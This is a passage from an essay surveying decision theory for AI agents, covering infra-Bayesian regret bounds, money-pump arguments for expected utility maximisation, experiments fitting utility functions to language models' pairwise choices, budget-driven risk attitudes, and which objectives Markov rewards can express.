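| Black balls | Measure of red | Measure of black | Constant | Value of choosing black | Value of choosing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
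| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent chooses black, as it planned. Under ordinary conditioning, black's lowest value was 0 because the urn might contain no black balls. But in that case yellow had a probability of 2/3 and would have paid the prize, and the constant adds this expected payoff to black's value. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, the constant would be 0. Black's lowest value would then be 0 and red's 1/3, so the agent would choose red. The agent therefore still makes both of Ellsberg's usual choices after the announcement.

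This works in general, because the updated value of $f$ is

$$\lambda E_\mu[Lf+(1-L)g]+c,$$

which is the value the a-measure originally gave to the whole plan of getting $f$ if the evidence arrives and $g$ otherwise. The lowest values are therefore the same as before, and the best plan stays best.

The ticket on the fair coin shows the same effect. If the agent would also have kept the ticket after "no match", then keeping it after "match" is worth $x/2$ of the prize from the remaining histories plus $(1-x)/2$ from the constant, which add up to half the prize whatever $x$ is. Selling for a dollar could leave the agent with almost nothing, so it keeps the ticket. It therefore avoids the 49-dollar loss, even though its probability for heads is as vague as before.

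An infra-Bayesian agent still violates separability, because payoffs it can no longer receive influence its choice. Unlike a resolute agent, it never has to overrule its present judgement, because the constant is part of its present valuation.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Keeping to a plan is of little use if the agent never improves the hypotheses behind it, so much of the later work is about how fast such an agent can learn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) considers an agent that repeatedly picks an action, called an arm, and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm $x$. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round, an adversary who can respond to everything that has happened so far picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for the chosen arm.

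Regret compares the agent's total reward with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. If $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T\cdot\max_x\min_{P\in h(x)}E_P[r]\;-\;E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^Tr_t\Big],$$

where the adversary makes the second term as small as it can.

One of Kosoy's examples is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood take one road to the beach or another to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, and the split between the two roads varies unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights themselves. The algorithm can learn the expected total but not the split, so it looks for the settings that work best under the least convenient split.

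Kosoy proves that regret in such problems grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about 10 times as large, so average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The result requires hypotheses in which each credal set depends only on the expected outcome and the constraints are linear equations. For example, a constraint can be "the trips average 6,000 a day" but not "the trips average at least 6,000". Some simple problems with inequalities have much worse bounds. The agent also usually has to see more than its reward, such as the traffic on each road.

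Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for these linear problems to

$$\tilde O\Big(Z\Big(\frac1s+1\Big)R\sqrt{WT}\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and $W$ is that of the space in which the constraints take their values. The earlier bound had $Z^2$ in place of $Z$. $R$ and $s$ describe the geometry of the constraints, and a smaller angle between the constraints and the boundary of the set of distributions means a smaller $s$ and a weaker guarantee. The number of arms doesn't appear, so there can be a great many.

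Their general result covers any problem in which each action has a convex set of outcome distributions. The agent keeps an estimate of what each action leads to and uses it to choose how to randomise between actions. Its regret is at most

$$2T\,d(\varepsilon)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here $\beta$ limits the total error of the estimates, $\alpha$ limits how much they overstate the reward, and $\delta$ is the probability that these limits fail. The function $d(\varepsilon)$ measures how much the agent could lose, even if it randomises as well as possible, because some hypotheses are still hard to distinguish from its estimate. A hypothesis is close to the estimate if it permits nearly everything the estimate predicts.

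The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. If the market strays too far from what the true hypothesis permits, that hypothesis's bettor profits. The rules keep the total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning for long. With finitely many hypotheses, doubling their number raises the limit $\beta$ by only about 0.69.

Another bettor wins when the market is too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, the arm pays 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is compatible with the hypothesis, but an agent relying on it would overestimate its reward indefinitely.

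Appel and Kosoy also show which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows more slowly than some power of $T$ below 1. A problem is learnable if $d(\varepsilon)$ shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and good enough estimates are available, but not if $d(\varepsilon)$ shrinks more slowly than every such power. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) finds a similar limit for prediction. The learner may name several possible labels, and it is right if one of them is correct and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. For any class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes in $N$ rounds is roughly constant, proportional to $\sqrt N$, or proportional to $N$, in which case the learner never really learns.

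The framework also covers episodic reinforcement learning, where an action in one step affects the state in the next. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, assuming a limit on the reward available in an episode. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$.

All these results weaken the realizability assumption, but they still require at least one hypothesis in the class to be true of the environment. We could ensure this by adding the hypothesis that anything can happen, but the reward it guarantees may be too low to be useful. Low regret means that the agent does about as well as its true hypotheses allow it to guarantee, so an agent with low regret may still do badly.

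### Computational cost

A learner that needs few rounds may still need an impractical amount of computation in each one. Appel and Kosoy don't address this. It is an open question whether a fast algorithm can match their reinforcement learning bound.

Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a linear case. The arms form a ball, as do the outcomes, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the expected outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts very small, so the learner is optimistic because it overlooks many bad outcomes. The learner plays the arm that looks best and averages the outcomes. When the average strays too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and picks an arm again. It needs only about $\log T$ enlargements.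 Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, nearly the best possible, and the computing time is polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Examples are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the usual way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, and letting the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where learning is hard even though finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy.

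Hardness results concern the worst instances of a problem, so an approximate method might do well on the instances that matter in practice. But nobody has yet shown this for any of the rich classes of partial hypotheses that were the reason for adopting the theory.

### The price of pessimism

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by reasoning about the worst case in a game with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether the world is risky. They compared it with Bayesian agents that always took the arm with the higher expected reward.

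| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. It did much worse in mostly safe worlds. The better arm gives 0.4 more reward per round, so an agent that takes the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely the designer's prior is to be badly wrong, which the agent can't work out from its credal set.

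Defenders of the theory can reply that the agent need not be so pessimistic if it has more informative hypotheses. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against all the true ones does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. Suppose one hypothesis is that the probability of black is at most 2/3, and another is that it is at least 1/2. If both are true, an agent with low regret must eventually do nearly as well as one that knows the second is true.

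But an agent can usually find out which hypotheses are true only by trying things. To achieve low regret in safe worlds, it would have to try the better arm, which the cautious agent avoids. Appel and Kosoy's bounds assume that rewards stay within a fixed range and that each round or episode starts afresh. Under those assumptions, a mistake loses only a limited amount of reward, and the agent can make up for it later. If the mistake is irreversible, the bounds are little help in deciding how much to explore. I think this is a more serious limitation than the pessimism.

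### Distance from trained systems

Aryal and colleagues' agent works only on problems without changing states, with a small number of hypotheses and candidate policies. It keeps the computation manageable by storing only the corner points of its infradistribution, which is enough because the update never creates new ones. Its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, so it doesn't achieve the $\sqrt T$ bounds.

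They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, leaving the transparent box has the higher average payoff if the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate, and the agent left it. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no set of distributions to be cautious about. The result shows the benefit of ranking whole policies and is not evidence for worst-case reasoning.

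Other reinforcement learning researchers, who work on robust Markov decision processes, already train agents for the worst case. As Appel and Kosoy explain, this usually means training an agent in a simulator and preparing it for every environment within a certain distance of the simulator. The designer has to supply both the simulator and the distance. Infra-Bayesian agents are meant to learn the set of environments to prepare for from the real world, but so far they have done so only in theorems and small examples.

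## Whether limited and existing AI agents fit the axioms

Money pumps also underlie a prediction that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility. Stephen Omohundro made this prediction in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in essays such as *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019). The argument is that an agent that violates the axioms can lose money, time or computing power and get nothing in return. Developers will train agents to avoid such losses, competition will eliminate the systems that keep making them, and an AI that can rewrite itself will have a reason to make its own preferences satisfy the axioms. If this goes on for long enough, nobody will be able to exploit the agent, and it will behave as if it maximised expected utility. If developers deliberately built an AI with incomplete preferences, it might therefore not keep them.

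The philosopher Adam Bales examined this argument in 2023. In a summary of his paper, Riley Harris lists three claims that the argument needs, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

The second claim fails for continuity, since violating it doesn't lead to a sure loss. (Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds as a prediction about advanced AI.) The third claim fails because almost any behaviour fits some utility function. Even the behaviour of an AI that pays to trade around a cycle fits a utility function that values different goods at different times. To predict an AI's behaviour, we need to know which utility functions it is likely to have.

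### Whether a flaw is worth fixing

The first claim concerns training and competition. A flaw in an agent's preferences does the agent no harm until someone makes offers that exploit it. That person must know the agent's preferences, have the goods to trade and see no easier way to profit. Fraud, threats and better information are usually easier, and they work just as well on an agent that obeys every axiom. Bales also points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, and that competition hasn't made them stop voting this way.

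Suppose an exploitable sequence turns up by chance once in 100,000 transactions and costs 5 dollars each time. An assistant that handles a million transactions a year loses 50 dollars, and its developer would gain more by improving the assistant's knowledge of markets. But a trader who discovers the sequence will repeat it, and can use it on a million copies of the assistant if they all have the same preferences. The pressure to fix a flaw is therefore strongest where people look for flaws and can exploit them repeatedly.

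Even then, the developer only needs to stop the losses, which doesn't require turning the assistant into an expected utility maximiser. A limit on repeated trades would stop them, as would a rule against taking anything worse than an option the assistant has already refused. Training also corrects only the losses that occur in training.

Self-modification can produce an AI that acts against the original AI's preferences. Suppose an AI prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and considers building a successor that ranks them in the order $A$, $B$, $C$. The successor will pay to exchange $C$ for $A$, which the original AI considers a change for the worse because it prefers $C$ to $A$.

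Bales makes the weaker prediction that optimisation will push AI towards expected utility maximisation, especially in common situations and when others try to exploit the AI. He is unsure how strong the push is. Some experiments have found that animals obey the axioms more closely than people do, perhaps because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more ways to be inconsistent.

### What limited agents lack

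An AI may be unable to obey the axioms even if it has every incentive to. Expected utility theory assumes that an agent has unlimited time to compute, knows every logical truth and has a complete list of what might happen.

An assistant that fits 20 meetings into 20 slots has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible schedules. At a billion schedules a second, scoring them all would take 77 years. The assistant will settle for a fairly good schedule, and it may settle for a different one if the same meetings arrive in another order. Even an agent that only has to behave as if it maximised expected utility would still have to find the best schedule.

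We can regard the assistant as approximating the old axioms, or we can change what it chooses between. In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's model, an agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends partly on how much computing the program does. A fairly good schedule after one second can then be better than the best schedule after 77 years, and the agent can satisfy the usual axioms. But finding the best program may be harder than the original problem, so the model defines ideal behaviour for a limited agent but doesn't give the agent a way to achieve it.

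Missing logical knowledge is a deeper problem. The rules of probability require an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1, so it must already know whether the smallest prime factor of a given 600-digit number ends in 7. For someone who can't find the factors, a probability of 0.25 seems sensible, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. But the rules forbid both 0.25 and 0.9, and someone who knows the factors can make a bet against either that is sure to win. Calling 0.25 an approximation doesn't explain why it is better than 0.9, so here we need a new standard. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one in 2016, called logical induction. It requires, roughly, that no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from the agent's probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

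An agent may also be unaware of some possibilities. Suppose the flight assistant gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two Fridays, and then discovers that the user could mean the Friday after a conference. Conditioning can't add this new possibility, because it only removes possibilities. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave axioms in 2013 under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If the new Friday gets 0.1, the other two get 0.54 and 0.36.

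The usual axioms can still hold before the discovery and after it, so we need an additional axiom to connect the two. A designer who knows that the list of outcomes is incomplete could also add "something else" to it. But there is no good reason to give that entry a precise utility, and a range of utilities would leave some options incomparable. In this case, a gap in the agent's preferences may describe its situation better than a complete ranking.

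### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers have also begun to measure how closely existing systems fit the axioms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, released in 2023 and 2024, and asked which outcome each model preferred. The model had to reply "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one position.

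They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(z),\qquad\text{with}\quad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. If the means are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time.

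Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, while random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models grew. The method did not guarantee this result, because the distances between outcomes came from how reliably a model picked one over another, not from gambles. But the average difference doesn't show whether the remaining differences follow a pattern like Allais's.

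The difference also shrank when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning. We would expect this from an agent with a single probability distribution. But an experiment can only detect ambiguity aversion if it offers the same prize on known and unknown chances, as Ellsberg's did.

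In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the fitted utilities still do not explain many of the answers.

One result conflicts with the convergence prediction. Among models with consistent answers about delayed payments, the more capable ones came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Consider an agent that values a payment in $n$ months at $1/(1+0.1n)$ of its amount. It prefers 1,000 dollars now to 1,080 in a month, but 1,080 dollars in 13 months to 1,000 in 12. If it chooses the later payment, then after a year it will want to switch to the earlier one, and a trader can charge it for the switch. The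 models would be exploitable in this way only if they always measured delay from the moment of choice. The experiment didn't test whether they do, because one of the options was always immediate.

### What forced choices hide

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with incomplete preferences will still answer "A" or "B" if it has to, and an agent that is indifferent between many pairs of options can still have complete preferences.

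Mazeika and colleagues found that some models reply "A" to certain questions whichever option comes first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car, though it consistently chose the money at 10,000 dollars and the car at 1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

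Averaging over both orders is a sensible precaution, because a model that always picks the first of several nearly equal options will seem to have cyclic preferences if we ask it to choose between $B$ and $A$, then $C$ and $B$, then $A$ and $C$. But a 50–50 split could come from a gap in the model's preferences as well as from indifference. We could test this by raising the offer slightly and asking GPT-4o to choose between 3,500 dollars and the car. If it still gave the label "A" in both orders, although it preferred 3,500 dollars to 3,000, it would not be indifferent in the ordinary sense. The amounts of 1,000 and 10,000 dollars are too far apart to settle this.

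The fitted model can also hide gaps. Suppose the assistant prefers the improved mortgage answer $A^+$ to $A$ but has no preference between either of them and the summary $B$. Let $A$ have a mean of 0 and $A^+$ a mean of 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let $B$ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The formula then predicts that the assistant picks $A^+$ over $A$ 98 per cent of the time, $A$ over $B$ 50 per cent and $A^+$ over $B$ 54 per cent. This is almost exactly the pattern a gap would produce, but the model represents it as a single utility function with a lot of noise about $B$. The model no longer fits if the test also includes a better summary, $B^+$, that the assistant reliably prefers to $B$ but not to either long answer. The noise about $B$ would have to be small to match the reliable choice of $B^+$ over $B$, but large to match the lack of preference between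 $B$ and the long answers.

High predictive accuracy is weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. A model that left 11 per cent of pairs unranked and answered them arbitrarily could produce about the same figure, because a single ranking would still predict about half of those answers correctly. The paper also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

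In other tests, a refusal to choose counts as a failure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes tests of all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and a model passes the completeness test only if it makes a definite comparison. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt tells the model to maximise money. Mistakes in those two tests are therefore failures to follow an instruction, and they give little evidence of the model's attitude to risk when nobody specifies one.

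In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of investments described by expected return and standard deviation. They use "completeness" to mean that the model replies with one of the labels on the menu. With models whose inner workings are open, they could read the scores that determine the probability of each possible reply, and so measure both the strength and direction of a preference.

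Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings of the investments were almost perfectly transitive. However, an option's score could change when it was moved to another position or when a clearly worse third investment was added. Suppose the scores of two options differ by 2, which at the usual setting means the better one is chosen over the other 88 per cent of the time. If adding a clearly worse third option reduces the difference to 1, that share falls to 73 per cent but the ranking stays the same. If the difference had started at 0.5, the same shift would have reversed the ranking. A test that uses mostly easy choices can therefore make a model look much more stable than it is.

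The researchers also trained one open model to adopt preset attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. Consistent choices may therefore reflect a developer's training rather than any pressure to avoid exploitation.

### One noisy ranking or several

When a model's answers do form cycles, researchers usually treat the cycles as random errors around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

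Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a model picks $i$ over $j$. If it has one ranking and the errors have the same distribution for every item, then

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})\quad\text{whenever } p_{ij},p_{jk}\ge\tfrac12.$$

The models broke this condition more often than such errors could explain, and still broke it when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

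The condition does not cover models in which some items are noisier than others. In the mortgage example, the fitted utilities predict that $A^+$ is chosen over $A$ 98 per cent of the time and $A$ over $B$ 50 per cent of the time, but $A^+$ over $B$ only 54 per cent of the time. Some of the violations might therefore come from uneven noise. But such noise can't explain a cycle of majority choices like GPT-OSS 20B's, because a model with these utilities is always more likely to choose the item with the higher mean utility.

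Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws one at random for each answer. Suppose the rankings, from best to worst, are $A,B,C$; $B,C,A$; and $C,A,B$, and each is equally likely to be drawn. The model then picks $A$ over $B$ two-thirds of the time, and does the same for $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, although every ranking is transitive. A multi-utility representation also describes an agent with several rankings, but in this proposal a single ranking, drawn at random, decides each answer.

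Allowing several rankings often improved predictions of the choices. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.57 for human respondents and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Some of the extra rankings probably reflect different errors rather than competing values, since the effective number for OLMo 3 7B was 4.86 on city populations, where only one ranking is correct.

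A second experiment gives less support to the idea. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of moral vignettes, combining six levels of severity with two orders of presentation. No model satisfied any of three transitivity conditions in all 12 sets. The models did best on the condition that requires only a single ranking that they follow more often than not. Another condition requires choices to fit random draws from several rankings, and no model met it in more than half of its sets.

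This may seem odd, since several rankings should be able to explain more than one. But a random draw has to satisfy

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2,$$

because no ranking contains all three of these preferences. Suppose a model always picks $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$, and picks $A$ over $C$ only 60 per cent of the time. It usually follows the ranking $A,B,C$, but the sum is 2.4, so no mixture of rankings could produce its choices. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted must satisfy this inequality as well. Neither a single ranking nor a mixture of rankings is therefore a safe general description of these models, and how well each one fits depends on what the questions are and how the experimenter presents them.

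### Risk attitudes that come from a budget

An agent can also seem to have odd preferences even when it obeys all the axioms. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that add up rewards over a fixed number of rounds. Each reward goes into a budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, and it cannot lose more than it has.

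In the paper's example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's remaining patience. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget, a neutral user adds 1, a dissatisfied user subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied user subtracts 100. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward when losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
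| Moderate answer | 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 with probability 0.95, otherwise −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant picks the extremely detailed answer because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. If many rounds remain, an assistant with the same low budget instead asks harmless questions until it has built up some patience, because losing the user now would mean losing all its later rewards. In this example, the assistant no longer picks the risky answer once the number of rounds reaches somewhere between 100 and 200. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer.

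The assistant is maximising the same expected total reward in all three cases, though an observer might conclude that it is reckless in the first, timid in the second and risk-neutral in the third. The user, however, may suffer the whole loss of 100. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, because it still can't lose more than 10. The designer would instead have to add more than 8 to the reward for the harmless question.

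Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a similar game, but only as an illustration. A player starts with 1 dollar. A silver coin always pays 1 dollar, and a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose 10 dollars. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of about 6.88 dollars, and starting with silver gives 6.50. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold with three rounds to play and silver with ten, as the theory recommends. When the prompt told them to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver in the three-round game even without that instruction.

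Correct choices didn't always come from correct reasoning. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the final round's possible loss as 10 dollars even for budgets that couldn't cover it, but still chose silver. So before we attribute a risk attitude to a model, we have to know how many rounds it expects to play, what happens when it runs out of money, and how much computation it put into its answer.

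## When a single reward number can express an objective

A designer who trains an AI by reinforcement learning has to express what she wants as a reward for each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that she always can, because anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is a set of preferences between ways of behaving. Doubling every reward changes the sentence but not the preferences it expresses. Whether the hypothesis holds then depends on which preferences reward functions can express. No reward function can express a goal that leaves options incomparable, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

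### The fifth axiom

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express. They start with lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observation-action pairs. If the agent's preferences between these lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each whole history has a utility $u$.

We can turn a utility function over histories into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, a reward equal to the change in the utility of its history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to work it out. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

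For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t\cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with step $t$ added at the start of every history. For each step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$, the agent is indifferent between

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

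The axiom is easier to understand in terms of utilities:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink their difference in value, but it must shrink all such differences by the same factor, $\gamma(t)$, and can't reverse any of them. If $\gamma(t)=1$ and the agent has an even chance of each of two histories, it doesn't care which one the extra step delays, even if it strongly prefers one of them.

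The reward follows quickly. Let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and let $A$ be any history $h$. Then

$$u(t\cdot h)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

so $u(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is the discount on everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward and a discount of this form represent them. The discount can differ from step to step. If it is always 1, the agent maximises a plain total, and a step with a discount of 0 makes everything after it irrelevant.

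Some ordinary preferences violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a user values a booked flight at 10 and a better seat at 2 more. The assistant's first question lowers the value of the outcome to her by 1, and a second lowers it by another 3 because she is losing patience. The better seat adds 2 whether or not the assistant has asked a question, so $\gamma$ for asking must be 1. But asking one question raises the loss from asking another from 1 to 3, so $\gamma$ must also be 3.

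We can repair this by including the number of questions the assistant has asked in the description of each step. The first and second questions are then different steps and can have different rewards. Whether the axiom holds therefore depends on both the preferences and what the description of each step includes. Including the whole history would always work in principle, but the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that an agent could hardly learn from them.

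### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked at the problem from the designer's side. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of fixed-length histories. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose an assistant alternates between posting on two websites, in English (E) or French (F), and a policy fixes one language for each site. The designer wants one site in each language but doesn't mind which is which, so the policies EF and FE are acceptable, and EE and FF are not.

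Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for posting on the two sites, and let $\gamma$ be a constant discount below 1. Then

$$V(\text{EF})=\frac{r_1(\text{E})+\gamma r_2(\text{F})}{1-\gamma^2},$$

and the other values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

$$V(\text{EF})+V(\text{FE})=V(\text{EE})+V(\text{FF}).$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards works, whatever the discount. The task violates the fifth axiom because the language used on the first site reverses the preference on the second. French is better on the second site if the first was in English, and worse if the first was in French.

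If the designer needs only one acceptable policy, she can give a reward of 1 for English on the first site and 1 for French on the second, which makes EF the best policy. But this reward ranks FE last, so if the first site stops accepting English, the assistant will post in French on both sites even though FE is still possible. A better solution is to record the language of the previous post and give a reward of 1 whenever the language changes.

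Some of Abel and colleagues' other examples are less worrying. In one, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but they produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues' assumptions rule out a preference between them. Another example is harder to dismiss. The task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, and any direction is acceptable. No Markov reward can express this task if the state is just the agent's position.

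A designer can check whether a task in a known, finite environment has this problem. Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. These comparisons give linear inequalities in the rewards, which standard software can solve. But if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

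They also ran the test on random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. There can also be a suitable reward for each environment separately but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters more to anyone who will deploy an AI in several places.

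### Two rewards and two ways to average them

The two-website task becomes easy if the assistant gets two rewards, one for English posts and one for French posts. After ten posts, the totals are (10,0) for EE, (0,10) for FF, and (5,5) for both EF and FE. The smaller total is 0 for the unacceptable policies and 5 for the acceptable ones. More generally, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some list of Markov rewards.

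If the reward is a vector (a list of rewards), the designer also needs a utility function that turns the totals into one number, and must decide when to apply it. Suppose each run is a week of posts and the utility is $\min(r_1,r_2)$, the smaller of the English and French totals. One policy tosses a coin each Monday and writes all ten posts in one language. Another uses both languages every week, but switching takes time, so it writes only four posts in each.

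| Policy | Weekly totals | Average of the weekly utilities | Utility of the average totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language, by coin toss | (10,0) or (0,10) | 0 | 5 |
| Both languages | (4,4) | 4 | 4 |

If $G$ is the list of totals from one run, the third column is $E[u(G)]$, the expected scalarised return, and the last column is $u(E[G])$, the scalarised expected return. They are the same if $u$ is a weighted sum. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that if $u$ is nonlinear, the order of applying $u$ and taking the expectation matters, and the two can have different optimal policies. In this example, the ranking reverses between the two columns.

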